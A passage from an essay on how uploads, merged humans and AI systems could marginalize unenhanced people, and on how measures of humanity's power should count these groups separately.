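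This resembles owner rule with 80 million owners, but it would be harder to reverse, because a government could redistribute shares in AI companies more easily than minds. Prices might also fall too slowly to help. If a procedure cost $1 million and became 20% cheaper each year, it would take about 21 years to reach $10,000. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds could think at least thousands of times as fast as people, so the first uploads might have tens of thousands of years of experience by then.

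People left behind could still live well. In Hanson's *The Age of Em*, emulations displace humans from most jobs, and he has described ordinary humans there as sidelined. The economist Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that robots would dominate people no more than workers dominate shareholders, since biological humans would have a great life. Caplan may be right about their income, but shareholders rely on courts and governments that other humans run, and in Hanson's world emulations might run those too. Hanson himself says that people who choose not to be copied in large numbers should expect to leave "a rich but marginalized lineage".

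Bostrom and Shulman suggest that everybody should get at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, which for eight billion people adds up to only 0.0008%. They also suggest, though they think the case is weaker, that the humans who exist at the time should control at least a significant fraction, such as 10%, distributed broadly among them. Even the smaller share could make everyone enormously rich. But neither share would give unenhanced people much say over how the remaining resources were used, and both depend on somebody powerful continuing to respect them.

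### What this means for measures that count humans

A measure of humanity's power can depend heavily on which beings count as human. Suppose unenhanced people hold 1% of all resources, merged people and uploads hold 59%, and AI systems hold 40%. Humanity's share is 60% if merged people and uploads count as human and 1% if they do not.

Averages can mislead in a similar way. If eight billion people each lose half their power while 80 billion uploads each have twice the power a person had before, average power rises by about 86%. The aggregate that Heitzig and Potham propose can mislead in the other direction, since every new copy lowers it even if nobody loses any power.

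It is therefore safer to publish separate figures for unenhanced people, enhanced or merged people, and uploads, along with the number in each group. A further figure should track everyone alive at the baseline, whatever they later become, so that adding newcomers to the totals does not hide what happened to the original population. If one lawyer were copied a thousand times, for example, researchers could see that the other lawyers had lost influence without first deciding whether the copies are human.
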